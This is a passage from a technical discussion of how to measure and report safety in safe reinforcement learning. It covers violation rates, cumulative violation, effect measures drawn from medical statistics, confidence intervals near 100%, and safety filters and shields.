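An average also hides the situations in which violations occur. Suppose a robot spends 1% of its time near a doorway and commits violations in half of that time, but is safe everywhere else. Its safety rate is 99.5%. A second robot that commits violations in 0.5% of its timesteps in every location has the same rate. An engineer could make the first robot much safer by keeping it away from the doorway, but the second would need a different remedy.

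In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) examined this problem on two Safety Gym tasks, where they allowed violations in at most 10% of timesteps. They estimated a "cost value" for each state, the discounted total cost the agent can expect from that state onwards. The 10% limit corresponds to a cost value of 10. They plotted the cost values of a batch of states during training. For TRPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that limits only the average cost, the values formed a roughly symmetrical hump peaking near 10, so the average was about at the limit and about half of the states were above it.

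A neural network produced the cost values, and Ma and colleagues note that accurate estimates of this kind are hard to obtain. Their test episodes are more direct evidence. On the Car-Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian, a similar method, had violations in 9.8% of timesteps at the end of training, just within the 10% limit. In 47 of 100 test episodes with the trained networks, the violation rate exceeded that limit.

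The paper's own method applies the limit separately to each starting state from which some policy could satisfy it. On Car-Goal it had violations in 6.1% of timesteps, and 8 of the 100 test episodes exceeded the limit. Some of this improvement must come from the lower average, which would leave fewer episodes over the limit even if the spread stayed the same. The method also earned less reward, 7.5 against 11.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. The comparison therefore does not isolate the benefit of treating states separately.

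Some states are unsafe whatever the agent does. Ma and colleagues use the example of emergency braking with a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. A car at 20 metres per second needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so no policy can prevent a collision with an obstacle 30 metres ahead. An agent that starts more often in such states will have a lower safety rate without being any worse at driving. If the designer can tell avoidable situations from unavoidable ones, reporting a separate rate for each would remove this effect.

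### Excess above the budget

The cumulative violation in *CRAX* keeps one distinction that the plain rate loses: it prevents safe periods from making up for unsafe ones. Let C(t) be the average episode cost of the policy after t timesteps of training, d the limit, and T₀ and T₁ the start and end of the training period. Then

CumViol = 1/(d(T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

with the integral running from T₀ to T₁. At each point, the formula takes the excess above the limit, or zero if there is none. It averages the excess over training and divides by the limit, so a result of 0.5 means that the average excess was half the permitted cost.

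For example, suppose the limit is 25, and an agent has an episode cost of 75 for the first fifth of training and 0 afterwards. Its average cost is 15, well within the limit. The cost exceeds the limit by 50 for a fifth of training, which averages 10 over the whole of training, so the cumulative violation is 10/25 = 0.4. If training lasted five times as long and the cost stayed at 0, the cumulative violation would fall to 0.08. Despite its name, this measure is an average over training, so, like the cost rate, it falls when training continues without violations. Comparing methods on either measure therefore requires equal training budgets.

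*CRAX* compared four methods in this way on the easiest level of eight tasks, with ten seeds each. Two methods, PPOLag and PPOPID, adjust a penalty on cost as they learn, and PPOPID uses a controller designed to stop the penalty from overshooting. The two were close at the end of training, but during training PPOPID exceeded the limit by less than PPOLag on every task where either exceeded it. A third method, P3O, learned faster than both on five of the eight tasks but had the highest cumulative violation on all but one.

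The contrast was sharpest on Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. Three of the four methods exceeded the cost limit during training, and P3O's average excess was greater than the limit itself. The fourth, FOCOPS, never exceeded the cost limit but barely learned the task. All four were within the limit at the end, so a table of final results would make them all look safe.

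A zero on this measure can also mean that the task was easy. On two of the eight tasks, no method ever exceeded the limit, and even an unconstrained algorithm finished within it. The measure uses the evaluated cost of successive policies, so it reflects how safe the policies were at various points in training, not how many violations the agents committed while exploring.

### Episodes that end early

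Many simulators end an episode when a robot falls over or leaves the permitted area, which changes both parts of the fraction V/T. Suppose a robot attempts ten episodes of 1,000 timesteps. In one, it falls at timestep 301 and can't get up, and every timestep on the ground counts as a violation. If the episode continues, there are 700 violations in 10,000 timesteps, and the safety rate is 93%. If the episode ends at the fall, the same fall produces one violation in 9,301 timesteps, and the rate is 99.989%.

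Ending an episode early may even keep its cost within the limit. In *CRAX*, the episode ends when the torso of a robot that can lose its balance leaves a certain range of heights or angles. The Pathway task adds a cost for falling, but the Velocity task only penalizes excessive speed, so a robot that falls there stops accumulating costs. If it broke the speed limit in every timestep, at a cost of 1 each, and fell after 20 timesteps, its episode cost would be 20. This is within the limit of 25, even though the safety rate per timestep is 0%.

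Early endings also change where the agent spends its training time. *SafeDreamer* notes that agents in Safety-Gymnasium start each episode in a safe region without obstacles. If an agent takes 50 timesteps to reach the first hazard, those timesteps are 5% of a 1,000-timestep episode but half of a 100-timestep one. An agent whose episodes keep ending early therefore spends more of a fixed training budget in the safe region, which raises its safety rate.

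Researchers can reveal such effects by reporting the number of episodes, their average length and why they ended. They can also keep the denominator fixed by counting the missing timesteps after a failure as violations, which would restore the 93% in the example. This suits a fallen robot that would have stayed on the ground, but it would exaggerate the harm of a brief collision after which the robot could have driven on.

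### The case for the plain rate

The plain rate, 1 − V/T, needs only two totals, but the alternatives all require further choices. EMCC depends on the length of a timestep, the cumulative violation in *CRAX* depends on the cost limit, and *CSPO* required a choice of how much early training to ignore. Numbers from papers that made different choices can't be compared.

The plain rate also includes violations during exploration, as Ray and colleagues intended. Later authors adopted the measure, sometimes under another name. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) calls it "cost regret" and plots it relative to an unconstrained algorithm.

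Another advantage is that readers can add up violations and timesteps. With the totals for two stages of training, or for several training runs, they can calculate the combined rate. They can't combine averages of the longest stretch in each episode when the run is divided up differently, because a stretch may cross a boundary.

For these reasons, the plain rate is worth keeping as the common figure, provided that T and the rule for ending episodes appear next to it. A curve of cumulative violations accounts for the run length. What else to report depends on the likely harm. For an overheating motor, it would be the longest violation in seconds and the highest temperature.

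## Expressing a difference between two rates near 100%

Suppose method A has a safety rate of 99.5% and method B has 99.9%, after equal amounts of training. The rates differ by only 0.4 percentage points, but in every million timesteps A has 5,000 violations and B has 1,000. If every violation does the same harm, B causes a fifth as much harm as A. A gain of a few tenths of a point can therefore be a real improvement in safety.

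A 0.4-point increase in the safety rate removes a much smaller share of violations near the middle of the scale than near 100%. Going from 50.0% to 50.4% reduces violations per million timesteps from 500,000 to 496,000, or by 0.8%.

### Five measures of one difference

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare how often people fall ill with and without a treatment. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) define the usual measures in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. In the formulas below, s is a method's safety rate and v = 1 − s is its violation rate.

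| Measure | Formula | 99.5% and 99.9% | 50.0% and 50.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | 100 × (s_B − s_A) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Violations avoided per million timesteps | 1,000,000 × (v_A − v_B) | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Risk ratio | v_A/v_B | 5 | 1.008 |
| Odds ratio | (s_B/v_B) ÷ (s_A/v_A) | 5.02 | 1.016 |
| Difference in log-odds | ln(s_B/v_B) − ln(s_A/v_A) | 1.61 | 0.016 |

The top two rows are absolute measures and contain the same information in different units. Medicine uses a third absolute measure, the *number needed to treat*, which is how many patients must take a drug for one of them to benefit. The equivalent here is 1/0.004 = 250, so B avoids an average of one violation every 250 timesteps.

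The other rows are relative measures. A risk ratio of 5 means A has five times as many violations as B in the same number of timesteps. Medical papers often turn this into a *relative risk reduction*, which for B is 1 − 1/5 = 80%.

*Odds* compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. A has 995,000 safe timesteps and 5,000 violations per million, so its odds of safety are 199 to 1. B's odds are 999 to 1, and the odds ratio is 999/199 = 5.02. The difference in log-odds is the natural logarithm of this ratio.

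Log-odds are easier to read in base 10 because they then roughly equal the number of nines in the probability, as *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains. A safety rate of 99.9% has log-odds of about 3, and 99.99% has about 4. A's rate of 99.5% has log-odds of 2.30, so B's rate of 99.9% is 0.70 higher on this scale. Near 100%, an increase of 1 in log-odds means a tenth as many violations.

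Logarithms also help when averaging ratios over several tasks. Suppose A has twice as many violations as B on one task and half as many on another. The ratios of A's violations to B's are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so A seems worse. But the ratios of B's violations to A's are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so B seems worse too. The natural logarithms of the ratios are 0.69 and −0.69, which average zero. Higgins and colleagues use the same pair of numbers to explain why analysts work with ratios on a log scale.

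### When safe and unsafe change places

The ratio of the two safety rates is 99.9/99.5 = 1.004, while the ratio of the violation rates is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Both are correct, so a writer could choose between them to make the gain look trivial or large. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, warn that the risk ratio for an event and the risk ratio for its absence can give dramatically different results when researchers combine several studies.

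The ratio of two safety rates is a poor measure near 100% because it is always close to 1. If method A has a safety rate of 99.5%, even a method that never committed a violation would have a ratio to A of only 100/99.5 = 1.005.

Swapping safe and unsafe reverses the direction of the comparison but leaves the size of the odds ratio the same. If we use the odds of a violation instead of the odds of safety, the ratio is 199/999 = 0.199, which is 1 divided by 5.02, and the difference in log-odds changes from 1.61 to −1.61. The odds ratio is the only one of these ratios with this symmetry. The difference in percentage points is also symmetric, changing from 0.4 to −0.4.

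The odds ratio is also the product of the two risk ratios:

odds ratio = (v_A/v_B) × (s_B/s_A) = 5 × 1.004 = 5.02

When both methods are safe nearly all the time, the ratio of their safety rates is close to 1, so the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of violation rates. The two differ when violations are common. In the SpeedLimit tests by Zhang and colleagues, the unconstrained algorithm TD3 broke the limit in 95.34% of timesteps and Recovery RL in 15.10%. The ratio of violation rates is 6.3, the ratio of safety rates is 18.2, and the odds ratio is 115. A reader who took 115 to mean "115 times as many violations" would overstate the ratio of violation rates by about 18 times. According to Higgins and colleagues, this kind of misreading is quite common in medical papers.

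Deeks and colleagues report no consensus on how important the symmetry is, and they consider the odds ratio the hardest of the measures to understand. The alternative to relying on symmetry is to agree on which outcome to count. Plumb, Halligan and Mallett (2020), in *The choice and definition of summary measure for meta-analysis of clinical studies*, point out that this choice is usually obvious, as with death, but sometimes not, as with attendance and non-attendance. Higgins and colleagues suggest counting the less common outcome as a rule of thumb. For safety rates near 100%, that is the violation, which is also the harmful outcome. The ratio of violation rates is therefore a good default, but the odds ratio is more useful in a study whose methods range from mostly unsafe to almost always safe.

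Neither ratio is defined if B has no violations, because both would divide by zero. Analysts usually add ½ to each of the four counts (violations and safe timesteps for both methods). If A has 5 violations in 50,000 timesteps and B has none, this gives 5.5/0.5 = 11. But the ½ is only a convention, and adding 0.1 instead would give 51. It is better to report "5 against 0 in 50,000 timesteps" without a ratio.

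### A precedent in tagging words

In *Ending-based Strategies for Part-of-speech Tagging*, Adams, Millar and colleagues (2013) discuss whether tiny gains in accuracy have any practical value in part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. (The date is that of the online copy. The paper is decades old, and the newest work it cites is from 1993.) A tagger with 95% accuracy already seemed easy to build, but it would mislabel one word in 20, which they considered unacceptable. They suggested that practical applications need 99% or better, so any consistent reduction of the remaining 5% was meaningful.

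The paper's best tagger was 97.5% accurate, compared with 97.0% for taggers based on whole words. The difference is half a percentage point, or 25 errors per thousand words instead of 30, so the whole-word taggers made 1.2 times as many errors.

Adams and colleagues worried about the 5% because errors multiply when a program such as a grammar checker builds on the tags. If errors were independent, a tagger with 95% accuracy would get every word right in only 36% of 20-word sentences. That share would be 54% at 97.0% accuracy, 60% at 97.5%, and 82% at 99%. The share of episodes without a violation is calculated the same way.

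Their experiments also show why the lower part of such a scale can be almost irrelevant. A version of the tagger that used only the last two letters of each word still labelled 83.9% of the words correctly, so better methods can differ only within the remaining 16.1 points. Safety rates can have the same problem, because a robot can score high by standing still.

The parallel supports paying attention to small differences, but it does not show that every reduction in errors is worth having. The argument relied on the belief that an application needed to reach 99%. A safety researcher needs a similar reason to value a small reduction, such as a limit on how many violations a machine can withstand.

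### The same halving at different rates

A method that reduces violations from two to one per million timesteps achieves a 50% reduction, as does one that reduces them from 5,000 to 2,500. The risk ratio is 2 in both cases, but the first method avoids one violation per million timesteps and the second avoids 2,500.

What a gain is worth depends on how long the system runs and how bad a violation is:

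harm avoided = T × (v_A − v_B) × h

Here T is the number of timesteps and h is the average harm per violation. The formula uses the same value of h for both methods. If each violation is a scuff that costs one cent, cutting violations from 5,000 to 1,000 per million timesteps saves $40. If each is a crash that costs $10,000, cutting them from two to one saves $10,000.

Total running time can matter just as much. The four-legged robot in *CRAX* has timesteps of 0.05 seconds, so a million timesteps take about 14 hours. Going from two violations per million timesteps to one would prevent one violation per robot in that time. With 1,000 robots running continuously, it would prevent about 1,700 violations a day.

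The formula uses the difference between the violation rates, not their ratio. This weakens the argument that gains near 100% are special. Going from 50.0% to 50.4% avoids 4,000 violations per million timesteps, as many as going from 99.5% to 99.9%. If every violation does the same harm and the system runs for a fixed time, the two gains are equally valuable.

The ratio is useful when the time is not fixed, because it measures how much longer a machine can run for the same damage, while the difference in points measures how much damage is avoided in a given time. If an operator can tolerate 5,000 violations before a machine needs replacing, method A reaches that number after one million timesteps and method B after five million. At a safety rate of 50.0%, a machine that can tolerate 500,000 violations also lasts a million timesteps, but improving the rate to 50.4% adds only about 8,000 timesteps.

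The ratio also reflects how many violations remain. The improvement to 99.9% leaves 1,000 violations per million timesteps, whereas the improvement to 50.4% leaves 496,000, probably still too many for the machine to be usable.

### Comparing gains from different starting points

Absolute and relative measures can rank real results differently. The table below gives both measures for the counts given earlier from Slack and colleagues (averages over runs) and *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (approximate totals over five runs).

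| Comparison | Unsafe cases | Out of | Difference in points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues, SAC and their method | 756 and 7 | 50,000 timesteps | 1.498 | 108 |
| Slack and colleagues, PARROT and their method | 13 and 10 | 50,000 timesteps | 0.006 | 1.3 |
| *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, CPO and RL-SGF, single integrator | 9 and 3 | 7,500 policies | 0.08 | 3 |
| *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, CPO and RL-SGF, differential drive | 56 and 34 | 20,000 policies | 0.11 | 1.65 |

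*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* credits RL-SGF with the highest safety performance on both robots. Its lead over CPO is larger on the differential drive if we measure it in points, but larger on the single integrator if we use the ratio. (Whether a lead of 3 against 9 could be due to chance is a separate matter.)

Such reversals are more troublesome when two methods have never been tested on the same task. Medical researchers face a version of this problem when they compare treatments indirectly. *Rank reversal in indirect comparisons* (Norton, Miller and colleagues, 2012) showed that the risk ratio, the risk difference and the odds ratio may rank the same treatments very differently.

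The gap in points and the risk ratio can also rank two papers on safe reinforcement learning differently. Suppose one paper raises the safety rate from its baseline's 99.0% to 99.6%, and another raises it from a different baseline's 99.80% to 99.95%. The first has the larger gap, 0.6 points against 0.15, but the second has the larger risk ratio, 4 against 2.5. If the tasks differ, neither measure can establish which method is safer.

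Readers may also want to know what a method would do on a new task. A gain in percentage points cannot always carry over, because adding 0.4 points to a baseline of 99.7% would give an impossible 100.1%. A ratio of violation rates avoids this problem. The same baseline has 3,000 violations per million timesteps, so if the method again has a fifth as many, it will have 600.

Evidence from medicine gives some support for using ratios here. Deeks and colleagues cite evidence that relative measures are, on average, more consistent across studies than absolute ones, and that risk ratios for a harmful event are more consistent than risk ratios for its absence. They suggest combining studies with a relative measure, then converting the result into an absolute one for a stated baseline risk. Assuming the same consistency in reinforcement learning would be risky. A method that prevents most collisions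 with walls may do nothing about speeding, so the ratio could differ greatly between tasks.

### Why relative figures persuade

A relative figure can also make people overrate a gain. The 2011 Cochrane review *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (Akl et al.) collected 35 studies with 83 comparisons between ways of presenting the same risk to health professionals and consumers. In some comparisons, people judged a treatment after seeing its benefit as either a relative reduction ("cuts the risk by 50%") or an absolute one ("from 10% to 5%").

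The review expressed the effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of the scores. These were the results for relative reductions compared with absolute ones:

| Outcome | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How well people understood the benefit | 0.02 | −0.39 to 0.43 |
| How large the benefit seemed | 0.41 | 0.03 to 0.79 |
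| How persuasive the figure was | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.81 |

People found the relative figures more persuasive but did not understand them any better. The evidence is stronger for persuasion than for perceived size, where the interval almost reaches zero. Akl and colleagues found no overall difference between health professionals and consumers, so expertise may do little to reduce these effects.

They rated the evidence as moderate quality, and none of the comparisons measured what people actually did. They found the number needed to treat harder to understand than either kind of reduction, which is a reason not to lead with "one violation avoided in every 250 timesteps".

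Reports of such effects often use very small risks. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* describes findings that clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug described as cutting the risk of death by 50% than one described as cutting it from 2% to 1%, although both descriptions can fit the same drug. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of breast cancer screening. "25% fewer deaths" sounds impressive, but it can describe the same data as one fewer death per 1,000 women, which implies a fall from four to three.

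The search for the Cochrane review ended in October 2007, so the review doesn't cover *Communicating Absolute Fracture Risk Reduction and the Acceptance of Treatment for Osteoporosis* (2022), which showed participants the benefit of treatment first in relative and then in absolute terms. After seeing the absolute figures, 23.7% declined a treatment they had previously said they would accept. Everyone saw the figures in the same order, so some of the change could have come from being asked twice.

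However, a low risk of fracture was the strongest predictor of changing one's mind, as we would expect if the absolute figures helped people notice that they had little to gain.

Words can shift judgements of rare events too. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* (Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 8,998 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read about a hypothetical vaccine that very rarely caused serious blood clots. Adding the label "very low risk" next to the number raised the share willing to take the vaccine by 3.0 percentage points. Adding a comparison with deaths in motor vehicles raised it by 2.4 points, and adding both raised it by 6.1 points. The side-effect rate was the same throughout. Calling a safety gain "dramatic" or "marginal" in a paper may influence readers similarly.

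All of this evidence comes from health decisions, and researchers reading tables of safety rates may react differently. But the evidence gives no reason to think that a relative figure alone would help them judge a gain. The logical objection also holds in any field, because "80% fewer violations" does not show how many violations there were.

### What to report

A comparison of two safety rates should give both counts of violations, the exposure behind each count, one absolute measure and one relative measure. For methods A and B, one sentence is enough:

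*In 1 million training timesteps each, A committed 5,000 violations and B committed 1,000, which is 4,000 fewer (0.4 percentage points), or one fifth as many.*

Standard advice in medicine is to report both the relative and the absolute reduction. *Understanding and communicating epidemiological measures of risk and benefit* recommends both because each conveys a different sense of a treatment's importance. Reporting the underlying rates also helps. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, a trial about statins, cites a review in which people judged benefits more accurately from the percentages with and without treatment than from a relative reduction.

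When rates are near 100%, reporting counts, as Slack and colleagues do, is better than reporting rounded percentages, because small rounding errors can greatly change the ratio of violation rates. A rate printed as 99.5% could be anything from 99.45% to 99.55%, and one printed as 99.9% could be 99.85% to 99.95%. The difference between them is then 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, but the ratio of violation rates could be anywhere from 3 to 11.

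If the exposures differ, authors should print the original counts and compare violations per million timesteps. They should write "one fifth as many violations" rather than "five times as safe", because the ratio of the safety rates is only 1.004.

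## The uncertainty of a single rate near 100%

A frozen policy that completes 498 of 500 test episodes without a violation has an observed safety rate of 99.6% per episode. Its true rate is the share of episodes that would be safe if the test went on forever, and the observed rate in a sample of 500 can be higher or lower. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range that researchers calculate from the data, using a method that produces a range containing the true rate in 95% of repetitions of the test.

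The calculation is simplest when the researchers fix the number of episodes in advance and the episodes are independent. (Neighbouring timesteps are not independent, so the formulas below don't apply directly to rates per timestep.) Each episode is then like the toss of a biased coin. If p is the true failure rate, the number of failures in n episodes follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

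### Why the textbook interval fails

Most introductory textbooks teach the *Wald interval*. If ŝ is the observed safety rate, it is

ŝ ± 1.96 × √(ŝ(1 − ŝ)/n)

The square root estimates the standard deviation of the observed rate, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For 498 safe episodes out of 500, the formula gives 0.996 ± 0.0055, or 99.05% to 100.15%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. If all 500 episodes are safe, 1 − ŝ is zero, so the interval has zero width even though 500 episodes can't prove that the policy never fails.

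One cause is that the bell curve is symmetric, while the distribution of the number of failures near 100% safety is lopsided, because that number is often 0, 1 or 2 and can never be negative. The other is that the formula estimates the spread from the observed rate, so a lucky sample with few failures also looks very precise.

Cutting the interval off at 100% removes the impossible values but doesn't improve its coverage. Suppose the true safety rate is 99.8%, an average of one failure in 500 episodes. A test of 500 episodes then has a 37% chance of no failures (0.998^500). When that happens, the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100% and misses the true rate. Overall, the interval covers the true rate in only 63% of tests.

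A common textbook rule permits the Wald interval if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5. With a true safety rate of 99%, a test of 500 episodes just meets this rule, but the interval covers the true rate in only 87% of such tests. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) called the coverage of the Wald interval "chaotic" in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, the standard comparison of such intervals, and concluded that the usual textbook rules "cannot be trusted". In a related paper, *Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion and Asymptotic Expansions*, they wrote that the Wald interval was in near universal use.

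### The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

The *Wilson interval* also relies on the bell curve, but it calculates the standard deviation from each candidate for the true rate instead of from the observed rate. It contains every rate s for which the observed rate is no more than 1.96 standard deviations away:

|ŝ − s| ≤ z × √(s(1 − s)/n), with z = 1.96

Solving this for s gives the two limits:

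[ŝ + z²/2n ± z × √(ŝ(1 − ŝ)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 498 safe episodes out of 500, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.99984 ± 0.00674)/1.00768, or 98.55% to 99.89%. Its limits always stay between 0% and 100%. With no failures, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), where n is the number of episodes and z is 1.96. For 500 episodes, this is 99.24%.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses the binomial distribution directly. With two failures in 500 episodes, its lower limit is the safety rate at which the chance of two or fewer failures would be 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which the chance of two or more would be 2.5%. Statistical software gives limits of 98.56% and 99.95%.

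| Safe episodes out of 500 | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 498 | 99.05% to 100.15% | 98.55% to 99.89% | 98.56% to 99.95% |
| 499 | 99.41% to 100.19% | 98.88% to 99.96% | 98.89% to 99.995% |
| 500 | 100% to 100% | 99.24% to 100% | 99.26% to 100% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. It usually covers more than that, so it tends to be wider than necessary. The coverage of the Wilson interval is close to 95% on average over the possible true rates, but it can be lower at particular rates, including some near 100%. These are the shares of 500-episode tests in which each interval would cover the true rate:

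| True safety rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87% | 96% | 98% |
| 99.8% | 63% | 92% | 98% |
| 99.97% | 14% | 86% | 99% |

The 86% looks worse than it is. At true rates of 99.8% and 99.97%, the Wilson interval misses the true rate only when chance produces extra failures and pushes the upper limit too low, so its misses understate the policy's safety. A claim that a policy is safe enough depends on the lower limit, which is almost the same under both methods.

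Clopper-Pearson is better for showing that a policy meets a requirement, because its guarantee holds for every true rate. Wilson is a reasonable default for tables and plots. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval for small samples, and the Agresti-Coull interval for larger ones. The Agresti-Coull interval adds about two safe and two failed episodes, then applies the Wald formula. This advice needs some care near 100%, where even a large sample may contain few failures. With 500 safe episodes out of 500, the upper Agresti-Coull limit is again above 100%.

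### Zero failures and the rule of three

When a test has no failures, a simple calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. The chance that n independent episodes are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper limit, find the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After 300 episodes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, so the strongest claim the test supports is that at least 99% of episodes are safe.

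This limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is that the true failure rate is higher. The Clopper-Pearson interval in the table above allows only 2.5% on each side, which changes the 3 to about 3.7. Its lower limit for 500 safe episodes is therefore 99.26%, while the rule of three gives 99.4%. A paper should state which version it uses.

Turning the calculation round gives the number of episodes, all of them safe, that a claim requires:

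| Claimed share of safe episodes | Episodes for 95% confidence | Episodes for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| at least 99% | 299 | 459 |
| at least 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| at least 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| at least 99.999% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Each extra nine in a safety rate requires ten times as many test episodes. With 1,000 test episodes per training run, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* could support a claimed safety rate no higher than 99.7% for any single policy. Supporting 99.99% with episodes of 1,000 timesteps would take about 30 million timesteps of testing, three times as many as Ray and colleagues used to train their simpler robots.

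Each failure during the test increases the number of episodes needed. To claim a safety rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, researchers need about 3,000 episodes with no failures, 4,700 with one, or 6,300 with two. They have to choose one of these plans before they start. If they keep extending the test until the results support the claim, a policy with a safety rate below 99.9% gets several chances to pass, and the confidence is lower than 95%.

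A policy's true rate also needs to be much better than the claimed rate for the policy to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is 99.9%, it has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a failure. Even if its true rate is 99.99%, it has a 26% chance of at least one failure.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars, with miles in place of episodes. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

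The required distance is so long because deaths are rare. Estimating the rate of an event a hundred times as common would take a hundredth of the distance. Testers can therefore estimate the rate of minor crashes much sooner than the rate of deaths, but they then need a reason to believe that a car with few minor crashes also has few fatal ones.

### Observed zeros and proved zeros

Only a mathematical proof can show that the failure rate is exactly zero, and only if its assumptions are true. Some papers that report no violations in training also prove that their method cannot cause any. These methods typically use a *safety filter*, a program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that could lead to a failure.

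The proof in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* starts from the largest set of states in which some policy can stay safe forever. This set excludes states in which a failure is already unavoidable, as in Ma and colleagues' braking example. The filter allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are inside the set, and otherwise substitutes an action that meets this condition. An agent that starts in the set is therefore still in it after one timestep and, by the same argument, after every later timestep. The argument does not depend on what the agent has learned, so it holds for any learning algorithm from the first timestep of training.

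The paper assumes that every episode starts inside the safe set, that the rules of the environment never change, and that a perfect filter exists. A perfect filter keeps the agent in the set and intervenes only when it has to. Of these two properties, the proof of safety needs only the first. The second matters for the paper's other main result, that filtering doesn't reduce the reward the agent can eventually earn.

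The experiments tested two filters on a simulated car in two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs for each. The first filter simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car would reach a state known to be safe, such as standing still. Agents with this filter committed no violations on either task. The second filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. Agents with this filter committed some violations, though fewer than agents without a filter. The paper attributes these violations to errors in the network's approximation.

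The paper compares the methods after 100,000 timesteps on one of the tasks, or 500,000 over five runs. Even if these timesteps were independent, zero violations would be consistent with a violation rate of 3/500,000, or 0.0006%. The proof covers training of any length, but it requires the filter's predictions to match what the car then does, which is much easier to arrange when the car is simulated.

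An observed count of zero can also be much lower than the bound a paper proves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam et al., 2021) trained a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, to hover near the ground. At each timestep, a "safety guide" planned 15 timesteps ahead and shifted the agent's proposed action if the probability of an unsafe state exceeded ε = 0.01. The paper proves that the expected number of unsafe states in T timesteps is at most εT, which is 10,000 in a million timesteps.

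Pfrommer and colleagues nevertheless report "perfect safety" over a million timesteps of training. They achieved this with a margin. An episode ended in failure if the quadrotor tilted by more than 0.5 radians, but the guide treated any tilt above 0.45 as unsafe. The proof supports a safety rate of 99%, and the only evidence for a higher rate is the count of failures in training. The reported results include only the best five of ten training runs, and selecting runs by performance could leave out some that were less safe.

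The guide also depends on two demanding assumptions: that the dynamics (the rules that determine how each action changes the state) are known, and that they are linear. They were linear in the experiment because the simulation used a linear approximation of a quadrotor's flight. A real quadrotor follows that approximation only while it stays close to a steady hover.

### Probabilities from model checking and from simulation

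For some systems, researchers can use *probabilistic model checking* to calculate the probability of a failure without running any test episodes. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this technique takes a model of the environment, with the probabilities of moving from state to state, and computes the probability of satisfying a rule such as not reaching an unsafe position within 30 steps. Researchers use the same kind of model to build *shields*, which block unsafe actions as safety filters do. The model can leave out everything irrelevant to safety.

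*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a shield that limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The agent starts each episode with a risk budget, for example 0.01, and must divide it among the possible next states. If an action leads to one state with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1, the agent can give the first a budget of 0 and the second a budget of 0.1, because 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A state's budget can't be smaller than the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from that state.

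The shield needs those lowest risks. Value iteration, the usual algorithm for computing them, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early makes states look safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a variant that gives an upper bound instead.

The paper proves that the agent stays within the starting budget throughout training, and describes this as training without constraint violations. But the constraint is a limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, set between 0.001 and 0.05 in the experiments, so the agent can still reach unsafe states. In a version of Pac-Man, the limit was 0.01 and training lasted 500,000 timesteps. If every episode ran for its full 1,000 timesteps, there would be 500 episodes, and the guarantee would allow the ghost to catch the agent in an average of five of them.

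In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) compared shields for Markov decision processes (MDPs) using both model checking and simulation. For most shields, they combined the agent, shield and environment into a single model and computed the probability of reaching a bad state. They could not do this for a shield that keeps changing as it observes the agent, so they simulated it for a million timesteps, or at least 20,000 episodes, and repeated this three times. They warn that the simulated values are statistically imprecise.

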